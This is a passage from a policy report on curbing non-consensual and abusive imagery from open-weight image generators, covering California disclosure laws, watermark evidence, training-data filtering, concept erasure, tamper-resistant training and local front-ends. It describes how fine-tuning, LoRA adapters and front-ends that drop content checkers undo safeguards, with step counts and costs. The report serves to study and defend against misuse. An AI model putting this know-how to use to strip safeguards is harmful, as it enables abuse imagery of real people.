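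Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) describes the rules for licensors as they stood in August. A provider had to require its licensees by contract to keep the system's ability to mark its output. It had to revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee had disabled that ability.

SB 1000 made the process less abrupt. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the provider must now tell licensees about their duties when it grants the licence. If the provider knows that an identifiable licensee has changed the system in a way that breaks the law, it has 72 hours to end the licensee's permission or send a notice. A licensee that receives the notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to report back. If the licensee doesn't, the provider must tell California's attorney general.

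The word "identifiable" matters a lot for open weights. Black Forest Labs knows which companies have bought a commercial licence and would have to act if it learned that one had disabled the marking, but it doesn't know who most of the people downloading a free model are. SB 1000 also doesn't require providers to monitor or investigate licensees, so a developer has no duty to find out who these users are.

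#### Sites that offer weights for download

AB 853 also applies to distribution platforms such as Hugging Face and Civitai. From 1 January 2027, a hosting platform may not knowingly make available a system that does not place the required disclosures (CalMatters, *AB 853*, 2025). SB 1000 kept this rule.

In principle, this could affect open-weight models more than any other part of the law does, because a few large sites handle so many of the downloads. The effect depends largely on how the courts read it. A site might argue that a model complies if the download includes a marking program, even though users can remove the program. If the courts required marks that users can't easily turn off, many existing image models would not comply. It is also unclear whether an adapter, which does nothing without a base model, counts as a "system".

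A hosting site violates the law only if it knows about the problem, which gives it some protection when a stranger uploads an altered model. A complaint about a particular model would make it harder for the site to claim ignorance. The penalty is $5,000 per violation. Each day counts as a separate violation for providers, large online platforms and camera makers, but the law doesn't list hosting sites under this daily rule.

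The rule also doesn't touch copies that people already have, or sites that ignore California.

#### Sites where people share pictures

AB 2713, which became law on the same day as SB 1000, addresses the loss of metadata during uploads. From 1 January 2027, it applies to social media, file-sharing, mass messaging and search platforms with more than two million monthly users. According to the text published by CalMatters (2026), these platforms must detect provenance data, show users whether it identifies a picture as AI-generated, and, where technically feasible, avoid knowingly removing it.

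The platforms need to act only on data that follows, or works with, widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. C2PA metadata seems to qualify, but a company's own watermark, such as SynthID, may not. A platform might therefore have no duty to look for that watermark in a picture that has lost its metadata.

| Who | Main duty in California | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a public generator | Hidden disclosure and a free checking tool | 2 August 2026 for large providers, 30 September for the rest |
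| Provider that licenses its system | Act within 72 hours of learning that a known licensee has broken the marking | 30 September 2026, in its current form |
| Site offering weights for download | Not knowingly offer systems that don't mark | 1 January 2027 |
| Large online platform | Detect, show and preserve provenance data | 1 January 2027 |
| Camera maker | Mark recordings by default, for new devices | 1 January 2028 |

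### What a missing mark proves

When OpenAI's checker finds no mark, it leaves open whether the picture came from an OpenAI model. The picture may be older than the marking system, or editing may have removed the metadata and damaged the watermark. Even a perfect checker would miss pictures from the many generators that add no mark.

Suppose that a share $a$ of the pictures under examination are AI-generated. Of those, a share $m$ came from generators that add a mark, and each mark survives with probability $s$. If genuine photographs never trigger the detector, the probability that a picture without a detected mark is AI-generated is

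$$P(\text{AI} \mid \text{no mark}) = \frac{a(1-ms)}{1-ams}$$

The figures below are invented and start from an even chance that the picture is AI-generated.

| AI pictures that had a mark | Marks that survive | Chance that an unmarked picture is AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 34% |
| 60% | 100% | 29% |
| 95% | 80% | 19% |
| 10% | 80% | 48% |

In the first row, a missing watermark lowers the chance that a picture is AI-generated from 50% to 34%, which is useful evidence but far from proof. Making the watermark indestructible would lower it only to 29%, because 40% of the AI pictures never had a watermark. Getting more generators to add watermarks would help more, as the third row shows.

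The last row is closest to a deliberate fake. Someone who wants to pass off a generated picture as a photograph has good reason to choose a generator that doesn't mark its output, and open weights make one easy to find. A missing mark is therefore almost no evidence that such a picture is real. Checking for marks can work well for sorting ordinary pictures on a social media site but badly for judging a supposed photograph of a politician taking a bribe.

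Marking genuine photographs doesn't depend on the cooperation of people who make fakes. Some camera makers already use C2PA, and California will require new cameras and phones to mark their recordings by default from 2028, where technically feasible. A photographer could then offer a signed original as evidence. But people will keep using older cameras for years, and a witness may have only a screenshot of a genuine photograph, so a missing signature won't prove that a picture is fake.

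## Safeguards built into the weights

Anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave out its output filter, but what the model learned in training is part of its weights. To limit what an open-weight model can do, developers can filter the training data, then fine-tune the trained model to suppress particular content, then train it further to make the suppression hard for users to undo. These methods also help hosted models, whose operators can fall back on filters and account bans.

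### How OpenAI filtered DALL-E 2's training data

OpenAI trained DALL-E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, far too many for people to check. OpenAI describes how it built classifiers to find the violent and sexual ones:

1. Staff defined what each category covered.
2. They collected a few hundred examples of pictures that did and didn't belong in it.
3. They improved the classifier in rounds, asking people to label the pictures most likely to expose its mistakes.
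4. They ran the finished classifier on the whole dataset and removed what it flagged.

In the third step, people labelled a large sample of flagged pictures to find harmless ones that the classifier had wrongly flagged. OpenAI also looked for violent or sexual pictures that the classifier had missed. It trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different parts of the labelled data, noted which pictures they tended to miss, and searched the unlabelled data for similar ones.

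OpenAI chose a strict threshold and lost about 5% of the dataset, most of it harmless. It accepted this loss because teaching a model something new later is much easier than making it forget.

To test the filters, OpenAI trained one GLIDE model on the full data and another on the filtered data. When asked for explicit or graphic pictures, the second model generally produced milder ones, though OpenAI doesn't say how much milder.

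OpenAI also removed near-copies from the training data, because earlier models had sometimes reproduced training pictures exactly. The reproduced pictures were mostly simple graphics that appeared many times with small changes, such as a clock showing different hours. Removing near-copies cut the dataset by almost a quarter. The model trained on the reduced dataset reproduced no training pictures in a test with 50,000 prompts, and people slightly preferred its output.

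### The effect on bias

Filtering the training data also increased the model's gender bias, which OpenAI hadn't expected. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered GLIDE model generated more images of men than women, and the filtered one generated almost only men. OpenAI suspected that its dataset showed women in sexualised images more often, and that the classifiers might be biased too. Either would make the filters remove more images of women than of men. The captions supported this explanation, since filtering made the word "woman" 14% less frequent and "man" only 6% less frequent.

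OpenAI's solution was to give some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. It trained another classifier to guess whether a picture $x$ came from the original dataset or the filtered one, and then calculated the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{original} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}$$

If the filter often removes a certain kind of picture, that kind is more typical of the original dataset than of the filtered one, so the surviving examples get a weight above 1.

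OpenAI illustrates the problem with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs, from which a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. If the dataset starts with 100 of each, 50 cats and 25 dogs remain. A classifier that can tell only cats from dogs should give a dog picture a 60% chance of coming from the original dataset rather than the filtered one, so its weight is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The same calculation gives a cat picture a weight of 0.75. With these weights, the cats and the dogs each count as 37.5 pictures, which restores the even split.

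Weights of this kind shrank the gap between "woman" and "man" from eight percentage points to two. The method corrects only the bias that filtering adds. If the original dataset shows mostly male chief executives, the model will still learn that pattern.

### How much filtering reduces unsafe pictures

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, ran a more thorough experiment. They trained the same image model several times and changed only the size of the dataset and the share of unsafe pictures in it. They then gave each model 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 prompts meant to produce unsafe pictures. With datasets of about eight million pictures, the results were:

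| Unsafe share of training pictures | Unsafe share of generated pictures |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

The 1.2% in the second row is what the dataset contained before filtering. Removing all of it reduced unsafe output by about a fifth, which is useful but modest.

The share of unsafe pictures in the dataset mattered more than their number. When Friedrich and colleagues put the same 96,000 unsafe pictures into a dataset of one million instead of eight million, the unsafe share of the output rose from 20.6% to 26.2%.

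With the harmless prompts, only about 1% of the pictures were unsafe, whatever the training data contained. OpenAI had worried that without filtering, DALL-E 2 might show explicit pictures to people who hadn't asked for them. In this experiment, filtering made a difference only when the prompts sought unsafe pictures.

A model trained on no pictures labelled unsafe still produced many unsafe ones. This could be partly because the classifier had missed some unsafe training pictures, so Friedrich and colleagues removed every picture that any of four classifiers flagged. The rate of unsafe outputs fell only to 13.6%. They think the model combines harmless things it has learned into something unsafe. For example, a model trained on pictures of people, knives and red paint can probably draw a stabbing.

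Switching to a text encoder trained for safety helped more, lowering the rate to 9.6%. But "unsafe" covered weapons and disasters as well as sexual content, so these figures are weak evidence about NCII in particular. The training pictures also came from other image generators. When Friedrich and colleagues trained on real web pictures, with none labelled unsafe, the rate was 23.1%.

### Stable Diffusion 2.0

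Stability AI used a filter made by LAION to remove adult pictures from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, a widely used open-weight model released in November 2022. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, told users that an open model could not have both children and sexual content, so developers had to "get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW".

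Kamachee and colleagues later counted the fine-tuned versions of each Stable Diffusion generation on Civitai that were tagged for sexual content. The last column is calculated from the ratio they give of these versions to the other fine-tuned versions.

| Generation | Adult pictures in training data | Versions tagged for sexual content | Ratio to other versions | Other versions, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
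| 1.x | Yes | 37,075 | 0.49 | 76,000 |
| 2.x | Filtered | 186 | 0.20 | 900 |
| SDXL | Not disclosed | 19,015 | 0.69 | 28,000 |

Generation 1.x has about 200 times as many sexual versions as 2.x, but this overstates the effect of filtering. Generation 1.x also has about 80 times as many other versions, so most of the difference arose because few people built anything on 2.x. If 2.x had attracted the same number of other versions but had 1.x's ratio of sexual to other versions, it would have had about 460 sexual versions instead of 186. This difference is still real, but much smaller than the 200-fold one.

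The filter probably caused some of this unpopularity. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who said people had "abandoned" 2.0 because it couldn't generate sexual content. The Decoder reports accusations of censorship and a plan by a group called Unstable Diffusion to raise money for unrestricted models. Other users were annoyed that the model no longer imitated their favourite artists.

That last complaint had a different cause. Stability AI had also replaced OpenAI's CLIP text encoder with one trained on LAION's data. Mostaque said that OpenAI's training data had included many celebrities and artists, while LAION's did not. A model that can't draw celebrities is less useful for making fake nudes of them, whether or not its training data included nudity. Kamachee and colleagues mention changes in architecture and community preferences as possible explanations alongside filtering,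 and the new encoder is an example of an architectural change.

Sexual versions became common again with SDXL, but the SDXL figures aren't independent evidence that the training data made the difference. Stability AI didn't say how much sexual content SDXL's training data contained. Kamachee and colleagues infer, partly from how people used the model, that the company had gone back to including it.

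Users who rejected 2.0 could keep using 1.x, so the filter may have made 2.0 much less useful for abuse without reducing total abuse by nearly as much.

A developer's bare statement that it filtered its training data is nearly worthless as evidence of safety. Alibaba reported that it scored all the training data for its open-weight video model Wan 2.1 for sexual content and filtered it, but people still made many sexual versions of the Wan models. The technical report has only one sentence on the filtering and doesn't give the threshold. A lenient one could have left a lot of explicit video in the data. Kamachee and colleagues asked Alibaba for details but got no reply.

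### Filtering and fine-tuning

Even a perfect training data filter can't stop users from later training the model on the content it removed. Mostaque made this point when he told critics they could fine-tune Stable Diffusion 2.0 on sexual content.

In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) studied Mostaque's other option, removing pictures of children from the training data. For legal and ethical reasons, they tested whether models could generate a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses. The best of more than 20 automatic detection methods found 94% of the pictures of children, so it would miss six million in a dataset with 100 million. After filtering, generating the substitute took only a few more attempts, and fine-tuning removed almost all of that difference.

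Creţu and colleagues tested what a perfect training-data filter would achieve by using a concept that Stable Diffusion 1.4 could not have seen. They chose Sprigatito, a catlike Pokémon that appeared after the model was trained. No prompt they tried produced it. After they fine-tuned the model on pictures from the web, 87 of 100 attempts showed Sprigatito wearing glasses.

Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering images of children out of training data gives closed models limited protection and open-weight models none. The conclusion about open-weight models is fair for a determined criminal, but filtering may still offer some protection against someone who would give up if the model didn't work straight away.

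Their filter also had side effects. One of the filtered models was worse at drawing playgrounds, presumably because most playground pictures had contained children, and the prompt "mother" tended to produce older women. Standard scores for picture quality mostly didn't reflect these changes. Friedrich and colleagues also found no measurable loss of quality from filtering, but such scores average over many subjects and could easily miss a problem like OpenAI's with male chief executives.

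### Suppressing content in FLUX.2

Black Forest Labs filtered the training data of its FLUX.2 models for nudity, pornography and known CSAM. It then fine-tuned the models in several rounds to suppress any NCII or CSAM that users might still create by combining other content. The fine-tuning also covered edits of uploaded photographs, where the user supplies the person's appearance, so the model doesn't need to have learned it.

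Cinder, the outside testing firm, tried about 3,800 prompts on the five open-weight FLUX.2 models and on rival ones. Some asked for forbidden content directly and others disguised the request. People then judged the pictures. In February 2026 Black Forest Labs reported two main results:

- The final models failed 77–98% less often than earlier checkpoints, which are copies saved during development.
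- They failed less than a tenth as often as other popular open-weight models, including models from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

These are large improvements, and the comparison with rivals is especially interesting because anyone can download those models too. But Black Forest Labs published only relative figures, so outsiders can't tell how often the released models fail. If an early checkpoint had failed on 500 prompts, the final model would have failed on between 10 and 115. If the checkpoint had failed on 50, the range would be 1 to about 12.

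Black Forest Labs also commissioned the tests, chose what to publish, and used the results to improve its models during development. Its rivals could not use the results this way. If later rounds used the same or very similar prompts, the final score may be better than the models would achieve on new ones.

The company's smallest models, the [klein] series, had the fewest failures. This is encouraging because they are the easiest to run at home. But they may be worse at following complicated requests, which would reduce failures without any safety training.

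The most important gap is that Cinder tested the models only as released. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that the evaluation couldn't measure what happens after users fine-tune a model or add a LoRA. The company expects its safeguards to make harmful changes harder, but it has published no test of this.

### FLUX 3 and other newer models

Less information is available about FLUX 3, which Black Forest Labs put on the EU market on 16 July 2026. The company's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a form required by the EU's AI Act, lists more than a billion images and more than a million hours of video as training data. It repeatedly describes the data as "safety-filtered" but doesn't explain what the filter removed or how well it worked. The form requires only a general description, so other developers can also leave out these details.

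Open-weight models don't seem to be getting safer on average. Friedrich, who works at Black Forest Labs, and colleagues tested 17 image models released between October 2022 and early 2026 and found that the share of unsafe pictures rose by about six percentage points a year. Part of the rise may come from newer models following prompts more faithfully, including harmful ones. This would make suppression more important, because a developer can't rely on a good model to misunderstand a harmful request.

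### How concept erasure works

Researchers have developed many ways to remove a concept, such as nudity or an artist's style, from a trained model. This is called concept erasure, or more generally unlearning. Most studies use harmless concepts, often the style of Van Gogh.

One popular method is ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion). A diffusion model can estimate the noise in a picture either with a prompt or without one, and the difference between the two estimates is what pulls the picture towards the prompt. ESD trains the model to go the other way. Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give the estimate that the model should learn to make as

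$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon(z_t, t, \varnothing) - \eta\left[\epsilon(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon(z_t, t, \varnothing)\right]$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy picture at noise level $t$, $c$ is the unwanted concept, $\varnothing$ is an empty prompt, and $\eta$ sets the strength. The estimates on the right come from an unchanged copy of the model. Suppose one number in the estimate is 2 without a prompt and 5 with the prompt "Van Gogh". With $\eta = 1$, the target is 2 − (5 − 2) = −1. After enough training, a user who asks for Van Gogh gets a picture that avoids the style.

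Other methods change different parts of the model. UCE calculates new weights directly, and Receler adds small trained components. One variant of ESD changes only the layers that connect the prompt to the picture. The model may then retain the appearance of a golf ball but lose its link to the words, in which case fine-tuning only has to restore that link.

### How easily erased concepts return

Erased concepts can return even when nobody is trying to restore them. Aladawi and colleagues fine-tuned erased models on pictures of other things, starting with closely related subjects. One model that had golf balls erased could generate them again after fine-tuning on only 50 pictures. A user who fine-tunes a model on a new drawing style could therefore undo its safeguards by accident. Friedrich and colleagues found a similar effect in models trained on filtered data. When they fine-tuned their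 cleanest model on a small set of safe photographs, its unsafe output rose by 8.7 percentage points.

The results varied a lot by method and concept. Aladawi and colleagues tried eight combinations. The concept stayed erased in four of them and came back in three. In the remaining one, the erasure had never worked.

Deliberate attempts to restore an erased concept are much more successful. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports training a LoRA on Van Gogh pictures for each of six models from which his style had been erased. After 100 training steps, five of the six produced the style in more than 80% of tests. The sixth, AdvUnlearn, still did not produce it in 72.5% of tests.

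UCE's erasure of Van Gogh held when Aladawi and colleagues fine-tuned on other subjects, but in the other study it was among the five that failed after fine-tuning on Van Goghs. A safeguard can therefore survive ordinary customisation and still be easy to remove deliberately.

### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

Some developers try to anticipate the attack. A method called IMMA simulates what an attacker would do and adjusts the model so that it doesn't work. Let $L(\theta)$ be the model's error on unwanted pictures when its weights are $\theta$. An attacker wants to make this error small, and one step of fine-tuning changes the weights to

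$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta)$$

where $\nabla L$ indicates the direction in which the error grows fastest and $\alpha$ is the size of the step. IMMA searches for starting weights $\theta$ that leave $L(\theta')$ large even after the attacker's steps. It repeats this many times, somewhat like a chess player who considers the opponent's reply before moving.

Such training can damage the rest of the model. Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) found in *GIFT* that IMMA made Stable Diffusion 1.5 worse at drawing and learning harmless things. Their own method, also called GIFT, alternates between two kinds of training instead of simulating the attack. One uses safe pictures to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. The other makes the model worse at the unwanted concept and pushes its internal signals for that concept towards random noise, so that less remains for an attacker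 to recover.

In a test with Van Gogh's style, a model whose knowledge of the style had been erased with ESD had relearned it by step 100 of the attacker's training. GIFT blocked relearning completely until about step 600. After that, the GIFT-protected model began to copy the attacker's training pictures but still couldn't apply the style to a new subject, such as a cat.

For sexual content, Abdalla and colleagues show results at steps 500, 1,000 and 2,500, and GIFT still held at 2,500. Kamachee and colleagues cite this as resistance to up to 2,500 steps, though the model may have lasted longer, since the published results stop there. But the simulated attacker had only 20 pictures, and GIFT protects against one concept at a time. Abdalla and colleagues say that GIFT doesn't guarantee full immunity and that better attacks might get around it.

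Aladawi and colleagues tried to stop fine-tuning from restoring concepts that other methods had already erased from a model. Their method stopped Van Gogh's style from returning in the one model where this had been a problem, and delayed the return of golf balls in another. It takes about six minutes, compared with two hours for Meta-Unlearning, an alternative that makes related harmless abilities break down if someone fine-tunes the model maliciously. Their method restricts which changes the defender makes to the weights. An attacker can ignore that restriction, so the paper overstates the result when it describes the method as ensuring that fine-tuning can't undo the erasure.

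### Claimed and independently tested resistance

Casper and colleagues reviewed research on defences against tampering, most of it on language models. Developers often report that their defences withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers tested them, the best lasted only several hundred fine-tuning steps, and ordinary unlearning methods failed within dozens of steps.

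This doesn't mean GIFT would fail after several hundred steps, because steps aren't directly comparable between an image model and a language model, or even between two tests with different settings. But it suggests treating the figure of 2,500 with caution until someone else has tried to break the method. Designers usually test a defence against a few attacks they have thought of, while an attacker can try different training pictures, step sizes and methods until one works. Defences that hold up better also tend to damage the model's general abilities.

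### What a fine-tuning step costs

In one step of fine-tuning, the software shows the model one or more examples, measures its error and adjusts the weights slightly. Suppose that a step takes half a second on a rented graphics card that costs $2 an hour. These numbers are invented, but they give a sense of scale:

| Steps needed | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 seconds | 3 cents |
| 300 | 2.5 minutes | 8 cents |
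| 2,500 | 21 minutes | 69 cents |

The difference between 300 and 2,500 steps matters to researchers comparing defences but hardly to an attacker. Casper and colleagues note that even when a model resists thousands of steps, an attacker may still overcome that resistance in minutes for tens of dollars.

Creţu and colleagues write the total time an attacker needs as

$$T = t_1 + t_2 Q$$

where $t_1$ is the time to modify the model, $t_2$ the time to generate and check one picture, and $Q$ the number of attempts needed for a high chance of success. Users of a closed model usually can't modify it, so its defences should make $Q$ very large. For an open-weight model, Creţu and colleagues think that $t_1$ should approach the time needed to train a model from scratch. By comparison, Friedrich and colleagues trained each of their fairly small models for 100,000 steps on eight data-centre cards,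 with 256 pictures per step. A defence that lasts for 2,500 small steps is nowhere near that.

Besides computing time, an attacker needs to collect suitable training pictures, learn to use the software and find settings that work. If a defence made 49 out of 50 attempts fail, the 21 minutes in the table would become about 17 hours on average, and a beginner might not know whether to continue. Casper and colleagues note that nobody knows how much of an obstacle the training pictures are.

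Only one person has to do the work of removing a safeguard, because they can share the result as an adapter for everyone else to download. A defence that takes a skilled attacker a week to break might protect a new model for only that week, unless distribution platforms remove such adapters.

### Why a higher cost may still matter

Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards on new models are useful even though older models without them are already public. They call the opposing view the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. Many people who make NCII are teenagers with little technical skill, and even a small obstacle may stop some of them. Kamachee and colleagues compare this to online piracy, where one study found that removing links to pirated films and music from search results increased legal sales by 11–14%, although the pirated copies were still available.

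The comparison is reasonable for casual users but has limits. Making piracy less convenient may work because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it instead. Someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no legal alternative, and we can't infer from the piracy figures whether they would look harder or lose interest.

Stable Diffusion 2.0's safeguards didn't help much while users preferred the older model. Safeguards on a new model matter more if it is clearly better than its predecessors, because people who stay with an old model then get worse images. FLUX.2 is a more promising case because Black Forest Labs' models are among the most capable open-weight image models. Safeguards on the best models could make the most convincing fakes harder to produce, even if cruder ones remain easy.

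A few hours of extra work probably makes very little difference to people who are already committing serious crimes. Creţu and colleagues have these people in mind when they say that filtering gives open-weight models no protection, while Kamachee and colleagues are thinking largely of casual offenders, so both can be right.

### Testing models after fine-tuning

A test of the original weights can miss the main danger, because much of the misuse comes from versions that other people have fine-tuned. Few developers test for this. Kamachee and colleagues looked at ten popular open-weight video models and found no developer that reported doing so. Among leading open-weight models of all kinds, Casper and colleagues knew of only one, OpenAI's language model gpt-oss, whose developer had reported deliberately fine-tuning it for harmful purposes before release.

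A test of built-in safeguards could give an outside team a fixed amount of time and money to remove them. The team should try several methods and settings, since a defence that stops one may fail against another. Besides fine-tuning the model, the team could merge it with another or compress its weights, both of which can weaken safeguards in language models. The results should include how much time and money each successful attack took and how good the resulting pictures were, because an attack is much less worrying if it leaves the model able to produce only blurry images.

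The law prevents most testers from trying to generate sexual content involving children. They have to use substitutes, as Creţu and colleagues did, and can't be sure that the results carry over.

Testing is most useful before the weights are public. Kamachee and colleagues suggest that developers could first let people fine-tune the model on the developer's own servers and watch what they try to teach it. If a safeguard proves easy to remove, the developer can still repair it or decide not to publish the weights.

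## Front-ends that run on the user's own machine

Someone who removes a safeguard from a model can share the modified model, but other people still need a way to run it. When Stable Diffusion came out, users had to type commands into a terminal. A local front-end replaces the commands with a window or web page where the user picks a model, types a prompt and presses a button.

Front-ends that run on the user's own machine range from open-source programs to consumer apps. AUTOMATIC1111 is an open-source web interface named after the pseudonym of the programmer who started it. InvokeAI is another open-source program. ComfyUI, developed by Comfy Org, lets users build the image-making process from separate blocks. Draw Things is a consumer app for iPhones, iPads and Macs.

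### How a front-end works

Some front-ends start a small web server on the user's own computer and open in a web browser that connects to it, so they are easy to mistake for hosted apps. According to InvokeAI's *YAML Config*, a reference page for the program's settings, its server accepts connections only from the same computer by default.

To make a picture, the front-end loads the weights and any adapters from the user's disk, runs the model with the user's prompt and settings, and saves the result. It doesn't need to contact the developer for any of this.

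Adding an adapter is simple arithmetic. For each table of weights $W$ that a LoRA changes, the front-end calculates

$$W' = W + sBA$$

Here $B$ and $A$ are the two small tables in the adapter file, and $s$ is a strength the user can set. A $W$ with 768 rows and 768 columns contains 589,824 numbers. An adapter of rank 8 can change it with 12,288 numbers, about 2% as many. The front-end does the same calculation whether the adapter teaches the model to paint watercolours or restores content the developer had suppressed.

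ComfyUI shows each part of the process as a box, called a node, and users connect the nodes themselves. A content checker is another node that they can add or leave out. Comfy Org's *Comfy Local* advertises more than 5,000 community extensions with over 60,000 nodes in total.

### Available and accessible models

Solaiman and colleagues divide accessibility, or whether people can use an available model, into three parts. Resourcing covers hardware and cost. Technical usability covers the interface and the skill it requires. Utility is what people can get out of the model, which depends, for example, on whether it supports their language.

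A closed model can be more accessible than an open one. In the talk *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman (2025) asked who in the audience had used a language model through a text box, and who had hosted one themselves using Python. Far fewer had hosted one.

Stable Diffusion became much more accessible while its weights stayed the same. When Stability AI released the model, it put the memory requirement at 6.9 GB on a graphics card and recommended Nvidia cards. Front-ends reduced the memory requirement in several ways. One is to store each of the model's roughly one billion weights in two bytes instead of four, which cuts their total size from about 4 GB to 2 GB. According to InvokeAI, one of these front-ends, this makes the pictures slightly worse. InvokeAI can also keep part of a model in the computer's ordinary memory and move it to the graphics card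 when needed, which is slower.

| Way to run Stable Diffusion | Hardware | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Original release | 6.9 GB of graphics memory | Run a script |
| AUTOMATIC1111 | 4 GB graphics card | Install the program, then use a web page |
| Draw Things | iPhone 11 or newer at launch | Install an app |

The second row comes from the README of AUTOMATIC1111's *Stable Diffusion web UI* (2022), which also mentions reports of the program running on 2 GB cards. The third comes from The Decoder's *Draw Things app brings Stable Diffusion to the iPhone*. The app's launch models included Stable Diffusion 1.4, which Stability AI had published in August 2022.

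According to a user review in Draw Things' App Store listing, the app kept crashing on a second-generation iPhone SE, and the developer explained that the phone's 3 GB of memory was too little to load the model. A later update to the front-end was enough to let the same phone make a picture in about five minutes.

Nobody knows how many people started using Stable Diffusion because of front-ends. AUTOMATIC1111's project on the code-sharing site GitHub dates from 22 August 2022, the day Stable Diffusion was publicly released, and had 152,053 stars by May 2025. Stars are bookmarks, so they indicate great interest but not the number of users. Better models and new features also attracted people.

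Having to install and operate awkward software had been a weak safeguard, since it put off people who were only mildly interested in misusing the model. Front-ends largely removed that obstacle for both artists and abusers. Solaiman and colleagues point to deepfake apps, which put a simple interface on top of an image model. Minors have been both makers and victims of NCII produced with these apps.

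### Defaults in four front-ends

Early versions of AUTOMATIC1111 included Stable Diffusion's output filter but left it off by default. The programmer, AUTOMATIC, then deleted it in a code change titled *remove NSFW filter and its dependency*, telling users to look among the optional extensions "if you still want it". The project's *Commit graph* (2022) dates this to 10 December 2022, less than four months after Stable Diffusion's release. The deleted file was 42 lines long and mostly loaded CompVis' classifier and converted pictures into the right format. AUTOMATIC replaced it with a general way for extensions to process finished pictures, including by filtering them.

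The README's long list of features doesn't include a watermark. But by default the program saves the prompt and settings inside each picture file, so the user can later load them and make a similar picture. This record can contain more detail than C2PA metadata usually does and is about as easy to lose, but it has no signature, so anyone can edit it.

ComfyUI leaves content checking to extensions. RunComfy's *ComfyUI safety checker* describes one that replaces explicit pictures with a black image. ComfyUI's README says the core program works fully offline and downloads nothing unless the user wants it to.

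Comfy Org also offers a desktop version of ComfyUI, which sends usage data only if the user agrees. Comfy Org's *Desktop Privacy Policy* (2026) says this data can include crash reports and the public names of extensions installed through its manager, but not prompts, generated pictures or models. Comfy Org could therefore learn that a consenting user had installed a face-swapping extension, but not whose face they had used.

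InvokeAI offers an NSFW checker, which blurs explicit pictures and adds a warning icon, and an invisible watermark, which hides the word "InvokeAI" in the picture. InvokeAI's *Invisible Watermark and the NSFW Checker*, last updated in July 2023, says that the watermark is off by default. It encourages people who plan to post pictures online to use the watermark, mainly because many computer scientists worry that generated pictures will contaminate the training data of future models. An earlier InvokeAI installer asked users whether they wanted the checker on by default.

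According to Draw Things' *Transform your creative vision into reality*, the free edition of the app downloads models from the company's servers and runs them on the user's device. Users can also import models from elsewhere. The app's App Store listing doesn't mention a content checker or a watermark.

According to its listing, the Draw Things app keeps prompts and images on the device. Its privacy label, however, lists "User Content" and identifiers that are not linked to the user's identity as data the app may collect. Both statements may be true, because Draw Things also offers optional image generation on its own servers, and the label covers the whole app.

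| Front-end | Content checker | Watermark | Source of models | Usage data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMATIC1111 | Off at first, an optional extension since December 2022 | None listed | Files the user chooses | None mentioned in the README |
| ComfyUI | Optional extension | None listed | Files the user chooses | Desktop version: only with consent |
| InvokeAI | Optional | Optional, off by default | Files or downloads the user chooses | No such setting listed |
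| Draw Things | None mentioned | None mentioned | The company's servers or the user's own files | Some, according to the privacy label |

None of these projects documents a content checker or watermark that is always on. An undocumented one may still exist, particularly in a program that changes every few weeks.

### What a front-end's makers can influence

Defaults probably matter a lot, because optional safeguards seem to get little use. In a discussion of code changes titled *feat: nsfw/watermark updates*, the InvokeAI developer lstein wrote that the NSFW checker and watermark had real use cases, "even if they aren't used all that frequently". That is one developer's impression, but it isn't surprising, since a watermark mostly benefits people other than the user who has to turn it on.

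A checker is also harder to run on a home computer than in a data centre. InvokeAI's checker needed 1.2 GB of graphics memory on top of the 3.4 GB for Stable Diffusion 1.5. It wouldn't run on cards with less than 6 GB, so someone with a 4 GB card could run the model but not the checker, even if they wanted both. On larger cards, the checker added about a second per picture.

Developers can also be open about a safeguard's limits. InvokeAI's team preferred the name "NSFW Checker" to "safety checker" because the classifier frequently missed violence and gore. The documentation warned that users with previews turned on might briefly see a coarse version of an explicit image before the checker blurred it.

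Front-ends tend to protect the user better than the people who might appear in the user's pictures. Some model files can contain malicious code that runs when a program opens them. InvokeAI scans for such code by default and labels the option to skip the scan as unsafe. But by default it also accepts models it can't identify. This makes sense for a free program, since users want protection from malware and may resent being told which models to use.

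The maker of a front-end also chooses which models to recommend. Draw Things offered eight at launch, including ones for anime and several animation styles, and a beginner might never try a model outside such a list. A front-end that listed only models with well-tested safeguards would steer some people towards them. Draw Things recently added FLUX.3 [klein], from a developer that says it filters its training data, but the app still lets people import other models.

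Updates can quickly deliver a better filter or a warning to users who install them. They can also weaken safeguards, as an AUTOMATIC1111 update did in December 2022. Comfy Org's settings description says the desktop version of ComfyUI can check for updates automatically, but someone who works offline can keep an old version indefinitely.

A front-end's makers have more control when the program sends work to a server. Draw Things' cloud service can check what its customers make on it. ComfyUI can connect to hosted models such as Google's Nano Banana, and InvokeAI has settings for OpenAI and Google accounts. The hosting company's filters and account rules apply to those requests, even though the user may be using the same interface as before.

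The maker of an open-source front-end can't impose safeguards on people who run it locally. If ComfyUI required a filter, a programmer could delete it and publish the altered program for everyone else to download. AUTOMATIC1111, another front-end, had 28,279 forks, or copies under other GitHub accounts, by May 2025. Most were probably not serious rivals, but any of them could have become one. Users can also load their model files in a different front-end.

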